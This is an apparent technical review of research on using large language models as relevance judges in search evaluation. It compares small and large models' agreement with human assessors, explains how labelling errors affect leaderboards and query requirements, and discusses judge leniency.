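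The researchers also report that smaller models are more sensitive to the prompt. This holds for Meta and OpenAI, whose small models vary about twice as much as their large ones. It does not hold for Anthropic and Cohere, and Claude-3 Opus, a large model, varies the most of all. GPT-4o hardly varies. Three prompts are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a buyer can't assume a badly chosen prompt won't affect a large model.

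Asking for an explanation before the label raised kappa for all nine models compared with the basic prompt. The average gain was 0.10 for the four smaller models and 0.07 for the five larger ones, though the explanations used more output tokens. A small model that writes out its reasoning may therefore provide some of the benefit of a larger one. This may not work everywhere, because Farzi and Dietz found no consistent gain over UMBRELA's prompt when they tried almost the same explanation prompt with LLaMA-3-8B on their three collections.

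Leaderboards also improved with model size here, though less than the labels did. Alaofi and colleagues used the utility prompt to rank all the systems that teams submitted in 2021 and 2022. Tau was 0.78 to 0.87 for the four smaller models and 0.85 to 0.94 for the five larger ones. No larger model did worse than the smaller one from the same provider.

### Forty-two sets of labels for the same passages

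Both studies used other people's prompts, and a small model may need a method of its own. The 2024 LLMJudge challenge tested many methods on the same 4,423 query–passage pairs from DL 2023, which Farzi and Dietz also used for that year. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) published the 42 sets of labels that eight teams produced, including nine baselines from the organisers.

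Four-grade kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29 and tau from 0.83 to 0.95. The highest kappa and the highest tau came from different entries. These seven show what size did and what other choices did:

| Method | Model | Kappa, four grades | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA prompt | GPT-4o | 0.286 | 0.901 |
| Fine-tuned on labels from DL 2019 to 2022 | Llama-3-8B | 0.282 | 0.918 |
| The same, plus the challenge's development labels | Llama-3-8B | 0.259 | 0.835 |
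| Fine-tuned by another team on DL 2019 to 2021 | Llama-3-8B | 0.176 | 0.952 |
| Relevance filter, then an average of three scores | Llama-3-8B | 0.201 | 0.888 |
| Relevance filter, then an average of three scores | Llama-3-70B | 0.265 | 0.935 |
| Relevance filter, then an average of three scores | GPT-4o | 0.239 | 0.897 |

The last three rows are the most useful for judging the effect of size, because a team from RMIT University ran a single method on three models. The method first filters out passages judged irrelevant, then averages three graded scores for the rest. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within one version of Llama raised kappa by 0.06 and tau by 0.05. GPT-4o, which most studies treat as the stronger judge, did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMIT team still described GPT-4o as the best performer in its experience, which suggests that results on one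 test set of 25 queries can mislead.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, closed almost the whole gap in one case. A Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on four years of TREC labels came within 0.005 of the best GPT-4o entry and produced a slightly better leaderboard. But adding more human labels to its training made it worse on both measures, and another team's fine-tuned version of the same model reached a kappa of only 0.18. Fine-tuning also requires thousands of human labels for a similar task. The model may partly be learning how NIST's assessors use the scale, which might not transfer to other assessors.

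The differences in tau are mostly too small to interpret. Rahmani and colleagues used human labels to rank the DL 2023 systems twice, first on all 82 queries and then on only the 25 in the test. The tau between the two rankings was 0.947, so the choice of queries alone can reorder several systems. Farzi and Dietz treated a difference of more than 0.005 in tau as meaningful, but with 35 systems, reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.003. Their finding that LLaMA-3.3-70B ranks systems better than GPT-4o on DL 2023 could easily be due to the sample of queries.

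### Shorter passages, unstable labels

A judge's labels can also depend on details of the input in ways that its average agreement doesn't show. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving judges summaries to read could save money. GPT-4o summarised every passage in at most 80 tokens and again in at most 120. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then graded the full passages and both sets of summaries with the UMBRELA prompt.

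The two models' results differ most on DL 2020. NIST's assessors gave 68% of those passages a 0. The table shows how many the models graded 0 and how well their leaderboards matched the human one under two metrics. Mean average precision (MAP) rewards a system for placing relevant passages early. It treats each passage as either relevant or not relevant, and this study counted grades 1 to 3 as relevant.

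| Judge | Text | Share graded 0 | Tau, MAP | Tau, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full passage | 57% | 0.874 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o | 120-token summary | 60% | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o | 80-token summary | 61% | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full passage | 54% | 0.738 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 120-token summary | 63% | 0.917 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80-token summary | 30% | 0.599 | 0.902 |

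GPT-4o's labels barely change, and its MAP leaderboard improves. Llama-3.1-8B gives a 0 to 63% of the passages with the longer summaries but to only 30% with the shorter ones. It therefore counts 70% of the passages as relevant with the shorter summaries, more than twice the human share, which makes MAP less able to separate good systems from bad ones. Its nDCG@10 leaderboard is best with the shorter summaries, probably because that metric depends more on which passages receive the high grades.

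Summarizing had changed the texts very little. Passages in this collection are already short, so each set of summaries came to about 3.8 million tokens of input, compared with 4.1 million for the full passages. A difference of 33 percentage points between two sets of summaries of nearly equal length is out of proportion to any loss of content. A fault in one of the runs could also explain it, and only repeating the runs would settle the question.

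The swing was smaller, but still present, on the 2024 RAG track. Llama-3.1-8B labeled between 13% and 36% of the passages as 0, depending on the text, and GPT-4o labeled between 21% and 26% as 0. This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is fragile, but the study can't show that small models in general are, because it compared only two models, which also differ in developer and training.

### How much of the difference is size?

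The small models in these studies were at several disadvantages besides their size. Some of these turn out to matter little.

Farzi and Dietz consider trouble with the output format a significant cause of the gap in performance, but the failures their software recorded are too few to explain it. The software recorded a 0 when it could not find a score in a model's reply, which happened for 1.6% to 1.9% of LLaMA-3-8B's replies and never for the 70-billion-parameter model. Even if every one of these failures had turned a correct label into a wrong one, raw agreement would have dropped by less than two percentage points and kappa by 0.02 to 0.03, while the kappa gap to GPT-4o on DL 2019 is 0.25. The software may also have misread some replies without recording a failure, since LLaMA-3-8B sometimes wrote things like "1: 2", which could stand for either grade.

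Failures can be far more common with other models. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which one open model returned 1,515 unusable replies for a set of 3,000 documents. Its kappa on two grades was 0.24, while every other model in the test reached at least 0.63. Anyone who saw only the kappas might have mistaken these failures for poor judgement.

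The fit between prompt and model explains more. UMBRELA's method comes from work with GPT-4, and its prompt is long for a model like FLAN-T5-large. With shorter prompts, that model's tau on DL 2020 was between 0.81 and 0.88 instead of 0.717, according to earlier work that Farzi and Dietz cite. In the LLMJudge challenge, one entry fed the answers to several short prompts into a small classifier trained on human labels. Rahmani and colleagues list FLAN-T5-large as the entry's main judge, together with GPT-3.5. The entry had a four-grade kappa of 0.17 on the pairs where FLAN-T5-large with the UMBRELA prompt had 0.06. The classifier accounts for some of the improvement, and GPT-3.5 possibly for some too, but FLAN-T5-large could evidently do better than its score with UMBRELA implied.

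Farzi and Dietz also tried a simpler prompt with LLaMA-3-8B and concluded that wording made no noticeable difference. That is fair for kappa on four grades, which changed by at most 0.014, but not true of the leaderboards. On DL 2019, tau was 0.894 with the UMBRELA prompt and 0.786 with the simpler one, a larger gap than any between models on that collection.

Models given the same prompt may not do equal amounts of reasoning either. Despite UMBRELA's instruction to give only a score, LLaMA-3.3-70B sometimes wrote out the steps and LLaMA-3-8B often printed the sub-scores, so only some of the labels came after written intermediate steps.

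A model's generation can matter more than its price tier. In the LLMJudge challenge, ten entries that used only Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning, had kappas of 0.18 to 0.21 on the four-grade scale. The organisers' six baselines with GPT-3.5, an older commercial model, had kappas of 0.08 to 0.17. The prompts varied, but Llama-3-8B also had the higher kappa when both models used a version of the prompt by Thomas and colleagues.

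Finally, the models may have seen the older TREC labels in training. A large model can memorise more text than a small one, so leaked labels would make size look more useful than it is. In the five-model study, the gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-8B on the four-grade scale shrinks from 0.25 on DL 2019 to 0.12 on DL 2023, which is consistent with GPT-4o remembering some of the older labels. The summarisation study allows a better check. Its 2024 RAG labels appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so memorised labels can't explain GPT-4o's lead on that collection. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both agreed with people less there, but GPT-4o's lead in weighted kappa on full passages was 0.30, compared with 0.25 on DL 2019 and 0.28 on DL 2020.

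Model size probably still has some effect. The difference is in the same direction in all four providers' pairs and in the RMIT team's comparison of two Llama models from one version. The effect's magnitude is uncertain, and the smallest models' very low kappas are partly due to a prompt that suited them badly.

### Small models in 2026

Newer small models vary widely. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) ran the UMBRELA prompt on DL 2020 with six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They turned off extended reasoning in the two models that offer it.

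| Model | Kappa, grades 2–3 relevant | Kappa, grades 1–3 relevant | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.375 | 0.306 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.353 | 0.321 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.182 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.185 | 0.255 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.165 | 0.241 | 0.239 |

Farzi and Dietz used the same prompt on the same collection, so the first column can be compared with their two-grade results. Their LLaMA-3-8B had a kappa of 0.187, close to the 0.168 for Llama-3.1-8B here, which suggests that the two set-ups are comparable. Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.375, is slightly ahead of their LLaMA-3.3-70B at 0.344, but behind GPT-4o at 0.450. Its lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is within the variation that Bernardelle and colleagues found between groups of queries. The gap between Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B is 0.21, larger than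 the 0.16 between Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, so model family mattered more on this collection than having about nine times as many parameters.

Newer versions of a model were not always better at judging relevance. The three Qwen models improved from one generation to the next if only grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, but got worse if grade 1 counted too. Their weighted kappa scores were almost the same. The older Qwen2.5-7B had the grade distribution closest to that of the human assessors. The three weakest models gave far too many high grades. Aya-Expanse-8B gave a grade of 3 in 37% of its parsed answers, compared with 6% for people.

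The same study suggests that some small models contain more information about relevance than their grades show. The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model just before it answered, and trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) to predict the human label from them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's kappa was 0.248 (with grades 2 and 3 as relevant), compared with 0.168 for the model's own answers. The gains were similar for Aya-Expanse-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but the Qwen models' answers were better than their probes. The probes had an advantage, though, because they learned from human labels how strict to be. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to adjust the thresholds on the models' own grades.

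Outside search, *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for questions whose answer is a list of facts, used gpt-oss-120b to grade answers and then tested cheaper judges. Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters rescored 9,045 answers, and scores differed between judges by only about 0.02 on average. The paper recommends the small judges on this basis and predicts that model rankings would stay nearly the same. However, all 9,045 answers came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the test couldn't show whether the small judges favour some models over others. The reference scores also came from a model, so the small judges could match them by making the same mistakes.

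Of the 2026 studies, the one by Keller and colleagues has the best comparison of sizes. It used a larger and a smaller mixture-of-experts model from each of two families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion and Qwen3-30B has 30.5 billion, and both use about 3 billion per token. With the original TREC queries, gpt-oss-120b had four-grade kappas of 0.41 on DL 2019 and 0.39 on DL 2020, compared with 0.36 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. But gpt-oss-120b had a different prompt and used moderate reasoning before each answer, so its lead isn't due to the model alone.

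The researchers then had all four models judge the passages again with many machine-written descriptions of what the searcher wanted. A regression estimated each judge's effect on kappa with the other choices held constant. By this estimate, gpt-oss-20b's kappa was only 0.02 lower than gpt-oss-120b's on DL 2019 and 0.01 lower on DL 2020. Qwen3-30B's was 0.06 and 0.07 lower than Qwen3-Next's, although the two have almost the same number of active parameters. Qwen3-Next is also a newer design, so its advantage may not come from its larger total size.

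The pattern changed on Robust04, an older TREC collection made up mostly of news articles. The larger gpt-oss model beat the smaller by 0.07, but Qwen3-30B, the second smallest of the four judges, did best. It beat Qwen3-Next by 0.03, and both Qwen models beat gpt-oss-120b by more than 0.1. The choice of judge accounted for 78% of the variation in kappa on that collection. None of these 2026 tests includes the largest commercial models of that year, so they show small models catching up with the large judges of 2024 but leave the current gap between the smallest and largest models unmeasured.

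## How can a judge with many wrong labels still rank systems correctly?

A leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores. If a judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every system's results, the mistakes shift all the averages consistently, so the scores are wrong but their order stays the same. This is how FLAN-T5-large could agree with people on DL 2023 hardly more than chance and still put over 90% of the pairs of systems in the right order. But a poor judge also makes the differences between systems look smaller, so it takes more queries to detect them.

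### From error rates to scores

Suppose that a share P of a system's results is relevant. The judge labels a fraction TPR of these results relevant, along with a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − P. On average, the share that it labels relevant is:

score = TPR × P + FPR × (1 − P) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same equation for judges that mark answers right or wrong. The equation is a straight line that starts at FPR for a system with no relevant results and has a slope equal to the judge's discrimination. If TPR is greater than FPR, a system with more relevant results always has the higher expected score. If the two are equal, all systems have the same expected score, and if FPR is greater, the expected ranking is reversed.

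Here is the calculation for two systems, one with half of its results relevant and one with 60%.

| | System 1 | System 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share relevant | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Score from Judge A (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Score from Judge B (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Both judges rank System 2 first. The measured gap between the systems is 60% of its true size under Judge A and 20% under Judge B, percentages that equal the judges' discriminations. Judge A scores System 1 exactly right only because half the results are relevant, and at that proportion its misses and false positives happen to be equally common and cancel out.

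Anyone who knows the error rates can run the equation backwards:

P = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction turns Judge B's 0.72 back into 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It corrects the scores but doesn't improve the ranking, because it magnifies random noise as much as the gaps between systems. It also depends on good estimates of the error rates. If Judge B's FPR were estimated as 0.65 instead of 0.60, its corrected score would be 0.47. The same 0.05 error would change Judge A's corrected score from 0.60 to 0.56. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when discrimination is small. Even for a judge with Judge A's discrimination and unlimited automated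 labels, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled examples in one case to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1.

### The cost in queries

The equation gives expected scores, and a real evaluation has only a limited number of queries. Suppose the difference between the two systems varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.3, whoever does the labelling. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, the evaluation needs roughly this many queries:

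queries = (2.8 × 0.3 / gap)²

The number of queries needed is 71 with correct labels, 196 with Judge A and 1,764 with Judge B. Judge B requires nine times as many as Judge A because its gap is a third as large, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

Judge B probably needs fewer than nine times as many queries, because some of the variation between queries is real. System 2 may be much better on medical questions and slightly worse on recipes. A weak judge shrinks those differences along with the average gap, but it doesn't shrink the random labelling errors. If real differences made up half of the variance under Judge A, and the random errors were the same under both judges, Judge B would need five times as many queries. Errors also matter less when two systems return the same passage, since a wrong label then affects both scores.

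The GPT-3.5 pilot by Faggioli and colleagues suggests that a judge with many wrong labels can need far fewer extra queries than the simple calculation implies. Their counts on two grades give a TPR of 0.42 and an FPR of 0.17, so the model missed more than half of the relevant passages. Its discrimination (TPR minus FPR) was only 0.25, which means that, with equal variance, it would need 16 times as many queries as the human assessors. Yet on the same 53 queries, its labels separated 65% of the pairs of runs at the 5% level under MAP, compared with 72% for the human labels, a far smaller gap than a sixteenfold loss would have produced.

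Cheap judges also make it easier to add queries. In the 2024 RAG track, UMBRELA graded about eleven times as many queries as people graded entirely by hand. Extra queries reduce random error, but they don't reduce a judge's bias towards some systems.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that error rates are equal for all systems and that a system's score is the share of its results labelled relevant. Most leaderboards use nDCG, which isn't linear in the labels. With two relevance grades, its numerator is a weighted sum of labels, but its denominator, the score of the best possible ordering, also depends on the judge's labels.

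When a query has one truly relevant passage, a system scores 1 with human labels if it ranks that passage first and 0 if it misses it. If a lenient judge calls ten or more passages relevant, the best possible total over ten results rises from 1 to 4.54, so finding that passage adds at most 0.22 to the score. Queries with few relevant passages therefore count for less in the average. Two systems that do well on different kinds of query could swap ranks even if the judge made errors at the same rate on both. Four grades add a further complication because a label can then be wrong in twelve ways instead of two. The equation makes it plausible that nDCG leaderboards will still rank systems correctly, but only experiments can show whether they do.

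One experiment, by Fernandes and colleagues, does not fit the equation well. The equation describes scores such as precision over the first ten results, but their automated labels worked less well with that score than with nDCG@10. The labels were also usable with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends on how high the first relevant result appears. Precision probably did worse because relevant documents are scarce in specialised collections. If most of every system's ten results are irrelevant, the true gaps in precision are small and a few false positives can hide them. Fernandes and colleagues also found that asking the model for a rationale produced more stable rankings without reducing its tendency to score individual documents too high. This fits the equation better, because a bias that is similar for all systems does little harm to a ranking.

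The choice of metric also matters in *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025), where the judge follows a detailed rubric. OpenAI's o1 reasoning model used a sample of labelled passages to write rules for each grade, based on five criteria: the searcher's intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. Two Llama models then applied the rules, either directly or after reasoning through the criteria. The table shows how well their nDCG@10 leaderboards matched the human ones, measured by tau. The last column uses the 25 queries of the LLMJudge challenge.

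| Judge | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2023 (LLMJudge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, direct | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.845 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, with reasoning | 0.863 | 0.919 | 0.849 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, direct | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.556 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, with reasoning | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.701 |

Agreement on the four-grade scale was low, with kappas of 0.20 to 0.25, so most of these leaderboards are much more accurate than the labels behind them. Correlations with human scores were also consistently lower for single queries than for averages over all queries, as expected if averaging removes much of the error.

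But averaging didn't offset the 8B model's labeling errors on the LLMJudge queries. Its tau of 0.556 means that it reversed about 132 of 595 pairs of systems, compared with 46 for the 70B model. The same 8B model reached 0.931 with the UMBRELA prompt, so the problem was how it applied this rubric, not a general inability to rank systems. Reasoning before labeling recovered part of the loss for the 8B model and made almost no difference for the 70B model.

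Both models did badly when systems were ranked by MRR on the same queries. Their Spearman correlations with the human leaderboard were 0.34 to 0.37 without reasoning, although two simpler prompts gave 0.83 to 0.96 with the same models. Dewan and colleagues attribute the weak MRR and MAP results to labels that cluster in the middle of the scale. If nearly every passage gets a middle grade and that grade counts as relevant, the first result almost always counts as relevant, so all systems get nearly the same MRR. A judge can therefore separate high from low grades reasonably well but hardly separate passages at the threshold that a particular metric uses.

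### Most pairs are easy

Tau counts every pair of systems equally, including pairs that almost any judge could order correctly. With 50 queries and the same standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of misordering two systems depends on the true gap between them as follows.

| True gap | Correct labels | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 8% | 32% |
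| 0.02 | 32% | 39% | 46% |

If most pairs of systems are far apart, even Judge B will have a fairly high tau. The three columns differ most at intermediate gaps. When the gap is tiny, even correct labels can't reliably rank the two systems with so few queries.

For the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues published scores for 46 retrieval runs on 22 queries, once with NIST's human labels and once with labels from an ensemble of models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models. Under the human labels, about three quarters of the 1,035 pairs of runs differ by at least 0.05 in nDCG@30. Among the top ten runs, only 2 of the 45 pairs differ by that much.

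The ensemble reverses only pairs of runs that score within 0.03 of each other under the human labels. Based on a count from the published scores, it reverses about 40 pairs in all, which gives a tau of 0.92. Eleven of these reversals are among the top ten runs, where tau is only 0.51. Still, the same ten runs lead both leaderboards, with the same two in first and second place.

In the track's separate judging task that year, teams submitted 36 sets of relevance labels, and the best matched the human grade on only 30% to 34% of items. These labels weren't used for the leaderboard, so the two figures can't be treated as results for the same judge. Scores on single queries also scattered widely around the human scores. Leaderboard agreement was better for nDCG@100 than for nDCG@30, probably because nDCG@100 averages more labels.

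The same pattern had already caused a dispute over the 2024 track, which had 77 runs from 19 teams. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well a run performs. They had also tried two mixed procedures. In one, UMBRELA filtered the passages before people graded them, and in the other, people revised UMBRELA's grades. Neither produced a leaderboard closer to the fully manual one than UMBRELA did alone, so the organisers saw no clear benefit from human help.

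Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed after recalculating tau for 75 of the systems. Tau was 0.89 overall and about 0.84 without the 15 weakest systems, but only 0.51 among the top 20 and 0.56 among the top 15. Pairs within the top 20 make up 7% of all pairs but roughly 30% of those that UMBRELA's labels and human labels ranked in opposite order. The system ranked first under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels, and the system ranked first under human labels was sixth under UMBRELA's.

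This is a serious objection for anyone trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, since that comparison is always among the top-ranked systems. It is less clear that the judge is at fault. As Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, people graded only 27 queries and the scores came without error bars, so the human order of the leading systems is uncertain. A second group of human assessors would also reorder some of them. Without a tau between two groups of people on the same 20 systems, we can't tell from the 0.51 how much worse the model is than a person.

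*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also found that LLM judges had difficulty distinguishing close systems. It tested Google's models on high-quality artificial "oracle" rankings. Human labels showed a statistically significant difference between every pair of rankings, but labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge that ordered the rankings best, showed no significant difference between some pairs. Alaofi and colleagues point out that the study gives examples of such failures without counting them, and they set out to count them.

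### Flatter leaderboards

Alaofi and colleagues used the nine models described earlier to score all 63 runs from DL 2021 and all 100 from DL 2022, with the same queries as the human assessors. They ranked the runs by the human labels and measured the slope, meaning how much nDCG@10 fell per place. With human labels, it fell by 0.0059 per place in 2021 and 0.0041 in 2022. If the simple equation held for nDCG, a judge's slope divided by the human slope would equal its discrimination.

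The researchers also ran a paired t-test on every pair of runs to see whether the average difference per query was larger than chance would explain. The last two columns of the table show how often the test led to different conclusions with the model's labels than with the assessors' labels, usually because the difference was significant with only one set.

| Judge | Slope relative to human, 2021 | Slope relative to human, 2022 | Different conclusion, 2021 | Different conclusion, 2022 |
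|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.56 | 16% | 17% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.73 | 0.76 | 10% | 11% |
| Command-R | 0.64 | 0.66 | 17% | 15% |
| Command-R+ | 0.64 | 0.71 | 12% | 15% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 18% | 19% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.56 | 0.71 | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 1.15 | 1.12 | 7% | 6% |

There is good evidence that weak judges compress the differences between systems. Eight of the nine models produce smaller gaps between systems than human judges do. In seven of eight comparisons between models from the same provider, the larger model produces wider gaps, and in the eighth the two Cohere models tie. LLaMA3 8B compresses the gaps most, to about 40% of their size under human judges.

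Most models also missed real improvements more often than they found false ones, as the equation predicts if random error shrinks less than the gaps do. Contradictions, where both sets of labels showed significant differences in opposite directions, were very rare. LLaMA3 8B had seven among the 4,950 pairs from 2022, and the larger models had none in either year.

The slopes allow a rough estimate of a small judge's cost. LLaMA3 70B's slope is about 2.3 times that of LLaMA3 8B, so with similar variance the small model would need more than five times as many queries for the same precision. Its labels are only 4.5 times cheaper at Fireworks AI's standard rates, so it would save no money. It would probably need fewer extra queries than this estimate suggests, because some of the variance shrinks with the gaps. Still, comparing judges by price per label can be misleading when one needs more labels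 than another.

GPT-4o doesn't fit the equation, because its slopes are steeper than the human ones, which would require a discrimination above the maximum of 1. Either nDCG's behaviour explains this or GPT-4o's errors favour some systems over others. GPT-4o rarely missed an improvement that people had found, but it more often found significant differences where people had not. Its leaderboards were still the closest of the nine to the human ones, with taus of 0.94 and 0.92.

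### Missed differences or false ones?

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, report less favourable results. They compared leaderboards using measures that give the top places more weight, including RBO, and found that GPT-4's labels ordered the best systems poorly, as Clarke and Dietz also found. They also report a very high rate of false positives, meaning pairs of systems that differ significantly under the automated labels but not under the human ones. Alaofi and colleagues found that missed differences were more common than false positives for most of the models they tested, including GPT-4.

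The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Alaofi and colleagues | Otero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models | GPT-4 |
| Queries for the model and for people | The same | Different |
| Number of queries | Equal | Many more for the model, then equalised |
| Significance test | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test |
| Depth of results | First 10 | First 1,000 |

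With more queries, smaller real differences between systems become statistically significant. If people graded too few queries to detect such a difference, the model's correct finding counts as a false positive. This doesn't explain every false positive, because some still appeared after Otero and colleagues equalised the number of queries.

Using different queries for the model and the assessors probably matters more. Suppose one system really is better than another, and each set of queries has a 50% chance of showing a significant difference. Even if both sets had perfect labels, the model's set would show the difference and the human set would not in a quarter of cases, and each of these would count as a false positive for the model. Having assessors label a second set of queries would show how many of these cases come from the choice of queries alone.

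The remaining differences in method could change the results in either direction. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the per-query differences instead of their sizes, so it can detect a small, consistent advantage that a t-test misses when a few queries have extreme results. A list of 1,000 results includes many passages far below the top 10 used to compute nDCG@10, and a judge could be more or less accurate on those lower passages.

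Alaofi and colleagues' design better isolates the effect of the labels, because only the labels change between the two leaderboards. Otero and colleagues' design is closer to one practical use of LLM judges, labeling new queries that no person has graded. Their false positive rate suggests that significant differences found on such queries may not reappear in a human evaluation, but it combines the judge's errors with the effect of changing the queries. They tested GPT-4, so we also can't tell from their results whether a small judge would do worse.

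## Which errors are systematic, and which systems do they favour?

Labelling errors leave a leaderboard in the right order only if they occur at about the same rate for every system. In the earlier example, where 50% of one system's results and 60% of the other's are relevant, the judge's FPR could be 0.1 higher on the weaker system's results.

| | Weaker system (50% relevant) | Stronger system (60% relevant) |
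|---|---|---|
| Judge A, equal error rates | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Judge A, FPR 0.1 higher on the weaker system | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Judge B, equal error rates | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Judge B, FPR 0.1 higher on the weaker system | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Judge A just keeps the right order, and Judge B reverses it. The extra false positives add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the weaker system's score under both judges, but the gap they have to close is 0.06 under Judge A and only 0.02 under Judge B. In general, the order reverses when:

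extra FPR × (1 − P) > discrimination × true gap

Here P is the weaker system's share of relevant results. The largest tolerable FPR difference is 0.12 for Judge A and 0.04 for Judge B.

An error is system-dependent if its rate differs between systems. Predicting such errors requires knowing which passages a judge tends to mislabel and which systems return more of them.

### Leniency

Many judges are lenient, giving higher grades than people do. Fernandes and colleagues found this with all three of their models. Each of the four Brazilian auditors graded between 57% and 67% of the documents irrelevant, while the models did so for 26% to 52%, depending on the model and prompt. Ambiguous queries can't explain all of the difference, because the models agreed with the auditors on only 48% to 77% of the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously graded irrelevant, compared with 71% to 86% of the 66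 pairs they unanimously graded relevant.

The models also agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.91) more than with the auditors (0.32 to 0.53). The 0.91 is one model's agreement with itself under two prompts, but the models still seem to share many of their errors. Averaging several lenient judges would therefore not remove the leniency.

Larger models aren't consistently less lenient. In the LLMJudge challenge on DL 2023, the assessors' average grade was 0.90. By the label counts that Rahmani and colleagues published, the RMIT team's method averaged 0.74 with Llama-3-8B, 1.07 with Llama-3-70B and 0.60 with GPT-4o. Only Llama-3-70B was more lenient than the assessors, although it agreed with them best of the three. Among the organisers' baselines, however, GPT-4 was less lenient than GPT-3.5-turbo and closer to the assessors, averaging 1.00 to 1.05 across three prompts, compared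 with 1.15 to 1.19.

All seven entries that used GPT-4o were stricter than the assessors, with averages of 0.59 to 0.87. But GPT-4o was lenient on the 2021 and 2022 passages when given two of the three prompts in the next table. Leniency seems to depend on the model, the prompt and how strict the assessors were.

### How far to trust each label

A lenient judge's "non-relevant" labels are more reliable than its "relevant" ones. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) measured this in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, using the nine models and 4,222 passages described earlier, and published figures for the five larger models. Each cell gives results for the basic, rationale and utility prompts, in that order.

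| Model | Share of "non-relevant" labels that are right | Share of "relevant" labels that are right | Share of passages labelled relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.39 / 0.45 / 0.41 | 84% / 70% / 78% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.44 | 61% / 50% / 71% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.47 | 63% / 59% / 67% |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.68 / 0.53 | 53% / 31% / 57% |
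| GPT-4o | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 32% / 38% / 41% |

People labelled 33% of these passages relevant, so a random label of "non-relevant" would be right 67% of the time and a random label of "relevant" 33% of the time. The scarcity of relevant passages therefore accounts for part of the difference between the columns.

Much of the variation between models is a difference in strictness. With the basic prompt, the figures imply a TPR of about 0.93 and an FPR of 0.48 for LLaMA3 70B, compared with 0.67 and 0.15 for GPT-4o. The two models discriminate about equally well (TPR minus FPR is 0.45 and 0.52), but GPT-4o misses a third of the relevant passages, while LLaMA3 70B misses very few. The prompt can also change how strict a model is. Requiring GPT-4 to explain its reasoning reduced the share of passages it labelled relevant from 53% to 31%. This made its "relevant" labels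 more reliable and its "non-relevant" labels less reliable.

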